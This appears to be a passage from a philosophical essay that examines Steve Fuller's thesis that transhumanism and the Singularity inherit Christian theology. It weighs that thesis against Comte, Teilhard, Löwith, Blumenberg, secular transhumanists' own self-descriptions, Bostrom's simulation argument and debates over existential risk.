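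In his reply to Tanzella-Nitti, Fuller warns against Pelagianism, which he describes as measuring spiritual success by material success. Theologians usually define it more broadly, as the belief that people can achieve salvation by their own efforts, which Augustine spent years arguing against. Fuller follows Augustine in thinking that humans have fallen from a divine state, but he is closer to Pelagius in thinking that they recover it through science and technology.

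The comparison gives only weak support to the claim that the Singularity descends from Christianity. The closest matches, transformed bodies and the defeat of death, are not unique to Christianity. Zoroastrians, followers of an ancient Persian religion, also expected a resurrection and a perfected world, and Daoist alchemists in China looked for elixirs of immortality. The Singularity has no counterpart to salvation by grace through Christ, which would point specifically to a Christian source. Descent is still possible, since ideas can lose elements as they pass between groups, but showing it requires evidence of who took what from whom.

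### Comte's religion without God

Auguste Comte (1798–1857) openly proposed a successor to Christianity. According to his law of three stages, set out in the *Course of Positive Philosophy* (1830–42), every branch of knowledge passes through the same sequence. In the theological stage, people explain events by the wills of gods. In the metaphysical stage, they replace the gods with abstract forces and essences. In the positive stage, they stop looking for ultimate causes and search for laws that connect observable events. Astronomy reached this stage early. Comte thought that sociology, a word he made popular, would reach it last, and that society as a whole develops in step with knowledge.

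He later decided that a scientific society would still need a religion, and described one in the *System of Positive Polity* (1851–54). Believers in the Religion of Humanity worship the Great Being, which consists of everyone past, present and future who contributes to the common good. Comte gave them a priesthood trained in the sciences, nine sacraments, and a calendar of thirteen months with names such as Moses, Archimedes and Shakespeare. The last sacrament is a form of last judgement, which Kurzweil leaves out. Seven years after a person's death, the priests decide whether he or she deserves a permanent place in Humanity.

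Comte's account of death fits the Singularity badly. In his "subjective immortality", the dead survive only in the memories and actions of others, without resurrection or uploading. Comte also expected the final social order to be stable. He regarded progress as the development of order, and wanted scientists to work on socially useful problems instead of following their curiosity. Both he and Kurzweil claim to have found a law that arranges history in stages, but Comte used his to explain why the upheavals would end, whereas Kurzweil forecasts that the pace of change will keep doubling.

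Comte's idea of a collective Humanity that takes the place of God fits better, although it resembles Fuller's thought more than Kurzweil's. Comte excluded people who had only consumed what others produced, and he admitted animals that had served alongside humans. Fuller also treats "human" as a standard, one that some animals and machines may meet. He told the Texas students that much of our humanity lies in "intergenerational self-identification", the ability to count other people's victories as one's own. In 2020 he went further, suggesting that the meaning of a life may be something that other people experience. Comte would have recognised this as a kind of subjective immortality, which differs from Kurzweil's aim of staying alive. On Fuller's view, someone who could live forever might have a duty to make way for newcomers, who have no memory of the past and could bring radically new ideas.

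Fuller's chair bears Comte's name, but in the 2019 essay he traces the secular descent of Christian hope through Henri de Saint-Simon, the French social theorist who employed the young Comte as his secretary. Saint-Simon thought that humanity made decisive progress once people stopped fighting each other and began to fight together against nature. Fuller says Saint-Simon presented this as a "New Christianity", in which industry would end scarcity and restore the Garden of Eden. He adds that Marx accepted this theology but thought capitalism kept too much of the old military spirit. In Marx's scheme, individualism is a stage that people pass through before they identify with their whole species. Fuller has better evidence of influence here than he has for Kurzweil, because Saint-Simon's last book was called *New Christianity* (1825) and Marx knew his work. But this evidence concerns socialism,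 and neither the essay nor the dialogue with the students says that the Singularity comes from Comte, so that part of the ancestry is an inference from resemblance.

### Scientists and a Jesuit as carriers

If Christian hopes reached the Singularity through people who had given up Christianity, the most likely candidates are three British scientists, J. D. Bernal, J. B. S. Haldane and Julian Huxley. According to Lynch, *Knowledge* traces the wish to leave the carbon-based body behind to early twentieth-century biologists and chemists, including these three. Lynch finds in them a "curious fusion of modernist, Marxist, atheist, and eschatological themes", though "eschatological" is his word and not Fuller's.

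J. D. Bernal, who was brought up a Catholic and became a communist, published *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* in 1929. The title lists the soul's traditional enemies in Christianity, and Bernal proposes to defeat each with science. He overcomes the world with space colonies and the flesh by moving the brain into a mechanical body. The devil stands for irrational desires, which psychology would have to master. Decades before anyone wrote about a technological singularity, Bernal also expected people to link their brains permanently into compound minds, which would be practically immortal because they could replace their members one at a time.

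Haldane's 1927 essay "The Last Judgment" describes the end of the Earth without any act of judgment. Humans destroy the planet by drawing too much energy from the tides, while a species bred to live on Venus survives there. Huxley was the most interested of the three in religion. His *Religion without Revelation* also appeared in 1927, and in the 1950s he promoted the word "transhumanism". Fuller describes Huxley's version as fairly modest, with humans directing their own genetic future and eliminating diseases, much as modern medicine already aimed to do.

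Huxley also wrote the introduction to the English edition of *The Phenomenon of Man* by Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist. Teilhard thought that evolution leads towards more complex forms of consciousness. He believed that human minds were already forming a thinking layer around the planet and would eventually converge at what he called the Omega Point. Cabinet (2017) recounts that the Church forbade him to publish the book in his lifetime, and finds an "almost exact overlap" between his vision and Kurzweil's. In the 2019 essay, Fuller calls Teilhard the clearest, if controversial, exponent in recent Catholic theology of the view that technology extends the body and releases the full powers of the mind.

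Tipler took the name "Omega Point" from Teilhard, so his debt is plain. Kurzweil's is harder to establish, since he traces the Singularity to the mathematician John von Neumann. His account also resembles Teilhard's less closely than *Cabinet* suggests. Teilhard's Omega already exists and draws evolution towards itself, which allows him to identify it with Christ. He also keeps a place for grace. Kurzweil's account includes neither grace nor an existing endpoint that draws progress forward. He thinks progress continues because each technology makes the next one easier to build.

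### Löwith and Blumenberg

Fuller's 2019 essay cites the German philosopher Karl Löwith for the idea that humanity's fallen condition is a transition to a new world order. In *Meaning in History* (1949), Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress is a secular form of Christian eschatology. Most Greek thinkers had seen time as a cycle. Jews and Christians taught people to expect history to have a direction and a goal, and modern thinkers kept that expectation after they stopped believing in the God who guaranteed it. Löwith counts Comte among these heirs, which supports including him in the lineage. But Löwith thought that Christians had placed their hope beyond history, and that people who looked for salvation within history misunderstood both history and salvation. Fuller uses Löwith's genealogy without addressing this criticism.

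Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, replied in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). He argued that anyone who claims an idea is secularised has to identify something that belonged to Christianity and show that modern thinkers took it over. He did not think Löwith had done this for progress, because in eschatology an event breaks into history from outside, whereas progress extends into the future a process that people can already observe. Blumenberg traced the idea of progress to experiences in particular fields, such as astronomers' discovery that they needed observations from many generations, and writers' disputes over whether the moderns could surpass the ancients.

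Blumenberg argued that theories of progress so often sound religious because Christianity had taught people to ask about the meaning of history as a whole, and they kept asking after they stopped accepting its answer. In his account, modern thinkers felt obliged to answer the question themselves, and they stretched a modest idea of progress further than the evidence allowed. He called this *reoccupation*, meaning that a new answer takes the place left empty by an old one. Juozelis, who writes about Fuller, describes something similar when he calls transhumanism and posthumanism "ideological exploiters of seemingly obsolete forms of religiosity".

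Kurzweil's argument follows Blumenberg's pattern closely. He begins with a measurable trend in the price of computing and extends it to technology in general and then to the destiny of the universe. The trend does not come from theology, but theologians asked where the universe was going long before there were computers. Bernal reoccupies the old positions deliberately, keeping the three enemies of the soul but replacing the defences against them.

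Löwith's account fits Saint-Simon, Teilhard and Tipler better, because all three drew on Christian teaching and acknowledged it. Fuller's evidence is also strongest for these three, so he can show that Christian content passed into some modern hopes for a transformed humanity, including one version of a singularity. For Kurzweil's version, Fuller's evidence supports Blumenberg, because the question has a Christian history but the answer comes mainly from the growth of computing.

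Fuller's own view of progress makes it harder for him to prove more than this. He told Tanzella-Nitti that people come to understand a goal better as they approach it, and that it "may not be quite as one originally thought". If so, a future humanity might reach the goal and find little in it that Paul or Augustine would have recognised.

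## How secular transhumanists see themselves, and where Fuller disagrees

Most transhumanists trace their outlook to the Enlightenment. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, calls transhumanism "an outgrowth of secular humanism and the Enlightenment". Max More, the philosopher who gave the word "transhumanism" its current sense in 1990, compares it to secular humanism and Confucianism, which guide people's lives without belief in the supernatural. In Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, he classes it as a "eupraxsophy", a term the humanist Paul Kurtz invented for a nonreligious outlook that relies on reason and science and stresses an ethical and exuberant life.

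Bostrom co-founded Humanity+, the main transhumanist organisation, in 1998 under another name. The FAQ in its *What is Transhumanism?* denies that transhumanism is a religion but allows that it "might serve a few of the same functions", such as giving people a sense of direction. It also grants that very long life, unfading bliss and godlike intelligence used to be religious promises. So it accepts that transhumanism resembles religion in some ways, including some of its functions, but rejects the idea that transhumanism descends from religion.

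The membership is mostly secular too. In a poll by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank, about 60 per cent of readers were atheists and 11 per cent agnostics. Abdul, a contributor to the institute's website, cites survey findings from its director, James Hughes, that about 1 per cent of transhumanists gave transhumanism as their religion and up to about 15 per cent found some concept of God compatible with it.

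Kurzweil is harder to classify, because his account of how he reached his forecast is evidence against Fuller, but his account of what it means is not. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he answers the writer George Gilder, who had called his views a substitute for lost faith. Kurzweil grants the apparent similarities but says he began studying technology trends for a practical reason, to time his inventions well. Yet in the same book he says people need a new religion, because the old ones existed largely to rationalise death. Asked whether it would have a God, he answers "Not yet", since he thinks a universe saturated with intelligence would be about as close to God as he can imagine. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, adds that Kurzweil has described his work as a "spiritual quest".

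Secular transhumanists also draw on more theology than they acknowledge when they list their predecessors. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* includes the Renaissance philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola, who wrote that humans can sink to the level of brutes or rise to "the superior orders whose life is divine". In Pico's text, God says this to Adam. Bostrom then says the Enlightenment is often dated from Francis Bacon's *Novum Organum* (1620). Bacon ends that book by saying that humans lost both their innocence and their dominion over nature at the Fall, and that the arts and sciences can partly repair the second loss. This strongly supports Fuller's argument, although Bacon hoped to recover Adam's rule over other creatures and did not claim that Adam had been a god.

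### Scholars, critics and believers

Several scholars of religion doubt transhumanists' description of themselves as secular. Tirosh-Samuelson (2012), in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, argues that transhumanists turn religious themes into secular ones while giving technology the power to save. But she calls the part of the movement concerned with enhancing people now "straightforwardly secular", and finds the religious themes in the part that hopes for immortality in computers. Her conclusion that transhumanism as a whole functions as a religion therefore goes too far, since someone can want a drug for better memory without having any view about the end of history. She also expects transhumanists to develop rituals eventually, which suggests that they had few in 2012.

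The philosopher Boris Rähme draws a similar line between moderate and "profuse" transhumanism but calls the movement an ideology, because most of its members do not believe in anything supernatural. In *Transhumanist Religious Experience* (2026), Horváth and Lovász complain that both sides neglect what transhumanists feel. They cite a Mormon transhumanist who, after complications in childbirth, felt gratitude and fondness for the machines that had kept her and her son alive. Her case is good evidence that people can have religious feelings about technology, but she already had a religion to interpret them with.

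Geraci argues that Jewish and Christian apocalyptic beliefs not only resemble the forecasts of Kurzweil and Moravec, which he calls "Apocalyptic AI", but also produced them. The ancient writers longed to leave a corrupt world and expected God to give them glorified bodies in a new kingdom. Kurzweil and Moravec see the body as limiting the mind and expect evolution to release people into cyberspace. Geraci compares this with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories introduced their first robots, and where people more readily imagine a robot as a companion in this world. The comparison usefully includes a culture with a different religious history, though Japan and the United States also differ in many other ways. Geraci admits that nobody could have predicted mind uploading by studying ancient Christianity.

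Other writers use transhumanism's likeness to religion to discredit it. A column in the religious magazine First Things, *Transhumanism is Religion for Atheists*, calls it a "rather sad (in my view) and desperate attempt" to get the benefits of faith from a materialist world view. The columnist also cites the think tank's poll as evidence. But More and Bostrom would also predict a readership of atheists and agnostics, so the poll doesn't favor either view. Scholarship on the subject is sometimes polemical too. Horváth and Lovász read a 2017 essay by Tirosh-Samuelson as trying to expose transhumanism as a poor substitute for religion.

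Religious transhumanists welcome the likeness between transhumanism and religion. Hughes (2007) grants in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* that most transhumanists are secular but argues that believers can be transhumanists too. Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, goes further. Mormons already teach that humans can progress towards godhood and that God also progresses, so Cannon can treat technology as one means of that progress. A history on his website, *transfigurism 2019*, traces religious transhumanism back through Teilhard to Nikolai Fyodorov, the Russian thinker who wanted science to resurrect humanity's ancestors.

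Fuller agrees with Geraci that transhumanism descends from religion, and with Cannon that this is a good thing. Unlike Cannon, who argues as a Mormon, Fuller writes mainly for transhumanists who have no religion.

### More theology, less religion

In the 2020 conversation with FUTURES Podcast, Fuller agreed that transhumanism has many qualities of a religion but said it lacks a self-conscious theology. He thought it would be better off if it understood the theology and "got rid of a bit of the religion", and he attributed this preference to his Protestant sympathies. He did not say what should go, but judging by his other complaints in the interview, he meant the promise of personal salvation on a convenient date. He wanted believers who would work for a future they might never see, as many Marxists did, and said that otherwise "the thing is a fraud". Asked whether schools should teach transhumanism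 in science or in religious education, he chose religious education because the full-strength version would not be acceptable in a science class.

Fuller had made a more general case for theology in 2015, while discussing *Knowledge*. Giving a favourable twist to an idea from the nineteenth-century German philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach, he argued that theology is the least censored forum people have for discussing what they hope to become. In theology, abstractions acquire personalities and arguments turn into plots, so people can explore ambitions that would sound absurd in a laboratory. Fuller also complained that critics hold God to a higher standard of proof than other large ideas with indirect evidence, such as the latest cosmological theories or accounts of why states have authority. He called atheism purely negative and said that, at its most respectable, it is scepticism about whether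 anyone can settle God's existence. He compared it to the precautionary principle.

Feuerbach supports only part of Fuller's case. He argued that people project their own best qualities onto an imaginary God and should take them back. If he was right, theology shows what humans want but gives no reason to think that anyone made them to have it. Theology has not been especially free of censorship either, since the Church kept Teilhard's book out of print. Transhumanists also have another forum for their ambitions in science fiction, which the Humanity+ FAQ describes as the main place where writers explored transhumanist ideas after the Second World War.

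Fuller's complaint about the standard of proof has some force against people who accept speculative physics and dismiss God without argument. But physicists can often say which observation would make them abandon a theory, and Fuller names no such observation for God. His remark about atheism applies to few of the transhumanists he wants to persuade. Besides denying God, More and Bostrom hold positive views about reason, freedom and welfare.

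### The simulation argument

Fuller's reading of Bostrom's simulation argument shows how he finds theology in secular work. Bostrom published the argument in 2003 in a paper called "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" He assumes that a computer could be conscious if it ran the right program, and that a posthuman civilisation would have enough computing power to simulate the whole mental history of its ancestors many times over. He concludes that at least one of three statements is true:

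1. Almost no civilisations at the human level survive to reach a posthuman stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run simulations of their ancestors.
3. People with experiences like ours are almost all living in a simulation.

Suppose that a fraction *p* of civilisations become posthuman, and that a fraction *q* of those run an average of *N* ancestor simulations each. If a simulated history contains as many people as a real one, the fraction of people who are simulated is *pqN* / (*pqN* + 1). If *p* is one in ten, *q* is one in a hundred and *N* is a million, *pqN* is 1,000 and the fraction is about 99.9 per cent. Someone with no evidence about whether they are simulated should then believe that they almost certainly are. Since *N* could be enormous, the result changes only if *p* or *q* is tiny. Bostrom does not say which of the three statements is true, and suggests dividing one's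 confidence roughly evenly among them.

A student in the Texas class asked Fuller about the first statement. In his answer, which Brown and colleagues published, Fuller calls the statement very unlikely and says the Cold War gave humanity many opportunities to test it. He suspects that people who believe it assume, as Darwin did, that every species dies out. He describes the simulation argument as "a high-tech version of the argument from intelligent design" and accepts the third statement. He adds that people could discuss this sensibly if secular society were less hostile to religion.

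Surviving the Cold War is weak evidence against the first statement, because humanity could still fail to become posthuman. More importantly, Fuller does not mention the second statement, which must also be rejected to establish the third. If only one posthuman civilisation in ten million ran ancestor simulations, and the other figures stayed the same, *pqN* would be 0.01 and about 1 per cent of people like us would be simulated.

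Fuller could reject the second statement because he believes that to know something is to be able to make it, so a civilisation that wanted to understand its past might well rebuild it. But a faithful simulation would repeat every plague and massacre, with conscious victims, and posthumans might refuse to run one for that reason. If our world is a simulation, its makers either did not object to the suffering or thought the result was worth it. They would resemble the God of Fuller's theodicy, who he admits is not very compassionate.

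Cannon has tried to avoid this conclusion with what he calls the New God Argument. He reasons that a civilisation with enormous destructive power would probably destroy itself unless it were also unusually compassionate, so any creators who survived are probably kinder than we are. But to survive, they would need to cooperate with each other, and they could do that while caring little about the people they simulate.

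Simulators would fit some of Fuller's theology well. They would have made people in the likeness of their own ancestors, and "knowing" could mean the same for them as for us, except that they would know more. Bostrom compares simulators to gods, since they created the world their subjects see and could monitor or alter anything in it. But they would be finite, and might themselves live in someone else's simulation. The people they simulate would never have had any divinity to recover. The simulators would also need an origin. In Bostrom's argument they descend from a civilisation like ours, which presumably evolved, so explaining them would still require the Darwinian account that Fuller wants to replace.

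The comparison with intelligent design also misdescribes Bostrom's reasoning. A design theorist starts from some feature of living things that seems too well arranged to have arisen without a mind. Bostrom starts from an estimate of how many real and simulated people there are, and would reach the same conclusion even if nothing in nature looked designed. Someone who accepts the third statement, as Fuller does, agrees with the design theorist that the world had a designer, but Bostrom's argument alone does not establish this.

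### Nietzsche and risk without guarantees

If science shows that humans are only animals, the belief that first inspired them to do science collapses. Fuller finds this predicament in the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche, and in *Nietzschean Meditations* he presents Nietzsche as the futurist whom transhumanists need. Nietzsche thought that God was dead and that humans would have to create their own values. Fuller admires him for facing this without despair and for embracing risks that might end in failure or death. He contrasts Nietzsche with transhumanists who assume that "paradise is just around the corner if we accelerate a bit more". He wants them to say openly that lives may be lost along the way, and to take the risks themselves.

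Bostrom sees little connection between transhumanism and Nietzsche. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, he argues that Nietzsche hoped for personal growth in exceptional individuals rather than new technology, and that transhumanists, who care about everyone's freedom and welfare, may have more in common with the liberal John Stuart Mill. This is a fair description of Bostrom's own transhumanism. Fuller, however, is recommending an attitude to danger, and his recommendation doesn't depend on whether transhumanists have read Nietzsche.

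A greater difficulty is that Fuller's Nietzsche conflicts with his theodicy, in which total knowledge will finally justify every sacrifice. Nietzsche offers no such guarantee. Fuller can soften the conflict by treating progress as a hypothesis, so that the sacrifices are justified only if humanity succeeds. That is consistent, but then the theodicy can't help people who have to decide now whether to take the risk. Nietzsche would also have distrusted the wish for suffering to be justified. In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), he argued that people find the meaninglessness of suffering harder to bear than the suffering itself, and that Christianity won them over by giving it a meaning. He wanted people to affirm their lives, suffering included, without waiting for a later reward.

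Robert Frodeman, one of the two philosophers who taught the Texas class, reviewed the book in "Blank and Pitiless" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2020). He thinks its references to Nietzsche only set the scene for a project whose real goal is theosis. According to Frodeman, Fuller does not mind whether people reach it in de Grey's repaired bodies or Kurzweil's computers. Frodeman objects that the god Fuller has in mind is all-knowing and all-manipulating but not all-caring. He thinks transhumanists define humans by their skill with tools and neglect compassion and solidarity.

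Frodeman's best objection is that the proactionary principle depends on learning from failure, but since the atom bomb, a single failure could kill everyone and leave nobody to learn from it. People could learn from the harm done by early factories because plenty of them survived it, though he doubts that the workers would have agreed to suffer for later generations.

His other main objection is less convincing. Following Heidegger, he argues that to be human is to care and be cared for, and that nobody can care for an immortal, so transhumanism would end humanity if it succeeded. But people who did not age could still have accidents, lose friends or become lonely, and an uploaded mind would depend on whoever maintained the computer. He also complains that Fuller ignores the cost of enhancement and the politics needed to stop enhanced people dominating the rest. In the podcast, Fuller called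 inequality one of transhumanism's two most serious ethical problems and said it would need some kind of welfare state. He also described a "republic of humanity" in which very different beings would be equal citizens, but gave few details about how it would work.

### Fuller on existential risk

In the same conversation, Fuller complained that when transhumanists think collectively, they come up only with existential risk, the danger that humanity will die out or permanently lose its potential. He found it odd that they want superintelligence half the time and fear it the other half. He accused Bostrom of speaking "from both sides of his mouth" by promoting superintelligence and then asking for money to study how it might destroy everyone.

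Bostrom's support for transhumanism is compatible with his concern about extinction. In *Transhumanist Values* (2003), he denies that transhumanism entails optimism about technology and insists that people take the risk of extinction very seriously. In 2005 he wrote that anyone who builds a superintelligence should first have to make a strong case that launching it would be safer than not launching it. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he calculated that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years, because the future could contain so many lives. He and Fuller both give great weight to later generations, but Bostrom concludes that people should avoid irreversible mistakes, whereas Fuller wants them to accept more danger.

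Fuller is also wrong that transhumanists have no other collective concerns. The Humanity+ FAQ describes a democratic strand, associated with Hughes, whose supporters want economic equality and democratic participation as well as the freedom to use technology. Fuller could fairly say that this strand gets less publicity than the fear of extinction.

### Do the origins matter?

A secular transhumanist can accept everything Fuller says about Bacon and still ignore his advice. Chemists owe a good deal to alchemists but don't have to believe in the philosopher's stone. The historical theorist Zoltán Boldizsár Simon similarly argues that transhumanists who name the Enlightenment as their source do not have to accept all of it. The same must be true of Christianity. In the online discussion *The Singularity as Religion (yes/no links)*, one contributor grants that quite a few believers in the Singularity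 are "cult material" but treats the plausibility of the idea as a separate question.

People also don't need a theology to want to avoid death. The FAQ cites the Sumerian epic of Gilgamesh, which predates Christianity by some two thousand years and whose hero seeks a herb that will make him immortal. The FAQ holds that death should be voluntary, and that a person's decision to die would be regrettable but should be respected. This answers Fuller's worry about transhumanists who call people crazy for choosing to die.

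Fuller's best answer is that he is asking what transhumanists should aim for, which the wish to stay alive does little to settle. That wish gives people a reason to cure diseases and slow ageing, but not to prefer greater intelligence to greater contentment or to spread anything human through the universe. It gives a person even less reason to die in an experiment that may help strangers a century later. The belief that humans share a divine task would give people reasons for all three.

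Secular transhumanists can also supply reasons. Bostrom appeals to the value of the lives and experiences that posthumans could have, and a utilitarian can justify sacrifice by the number of people it helps. Fuller may doubt that anyone would risk their life for such reasons. But Marxists are his own example of people who suffered for a future they would not see. Although he traces Marx's hopes to Christian theology, most Marxists made their sacrifices without believing in God or acknowledging that origin.
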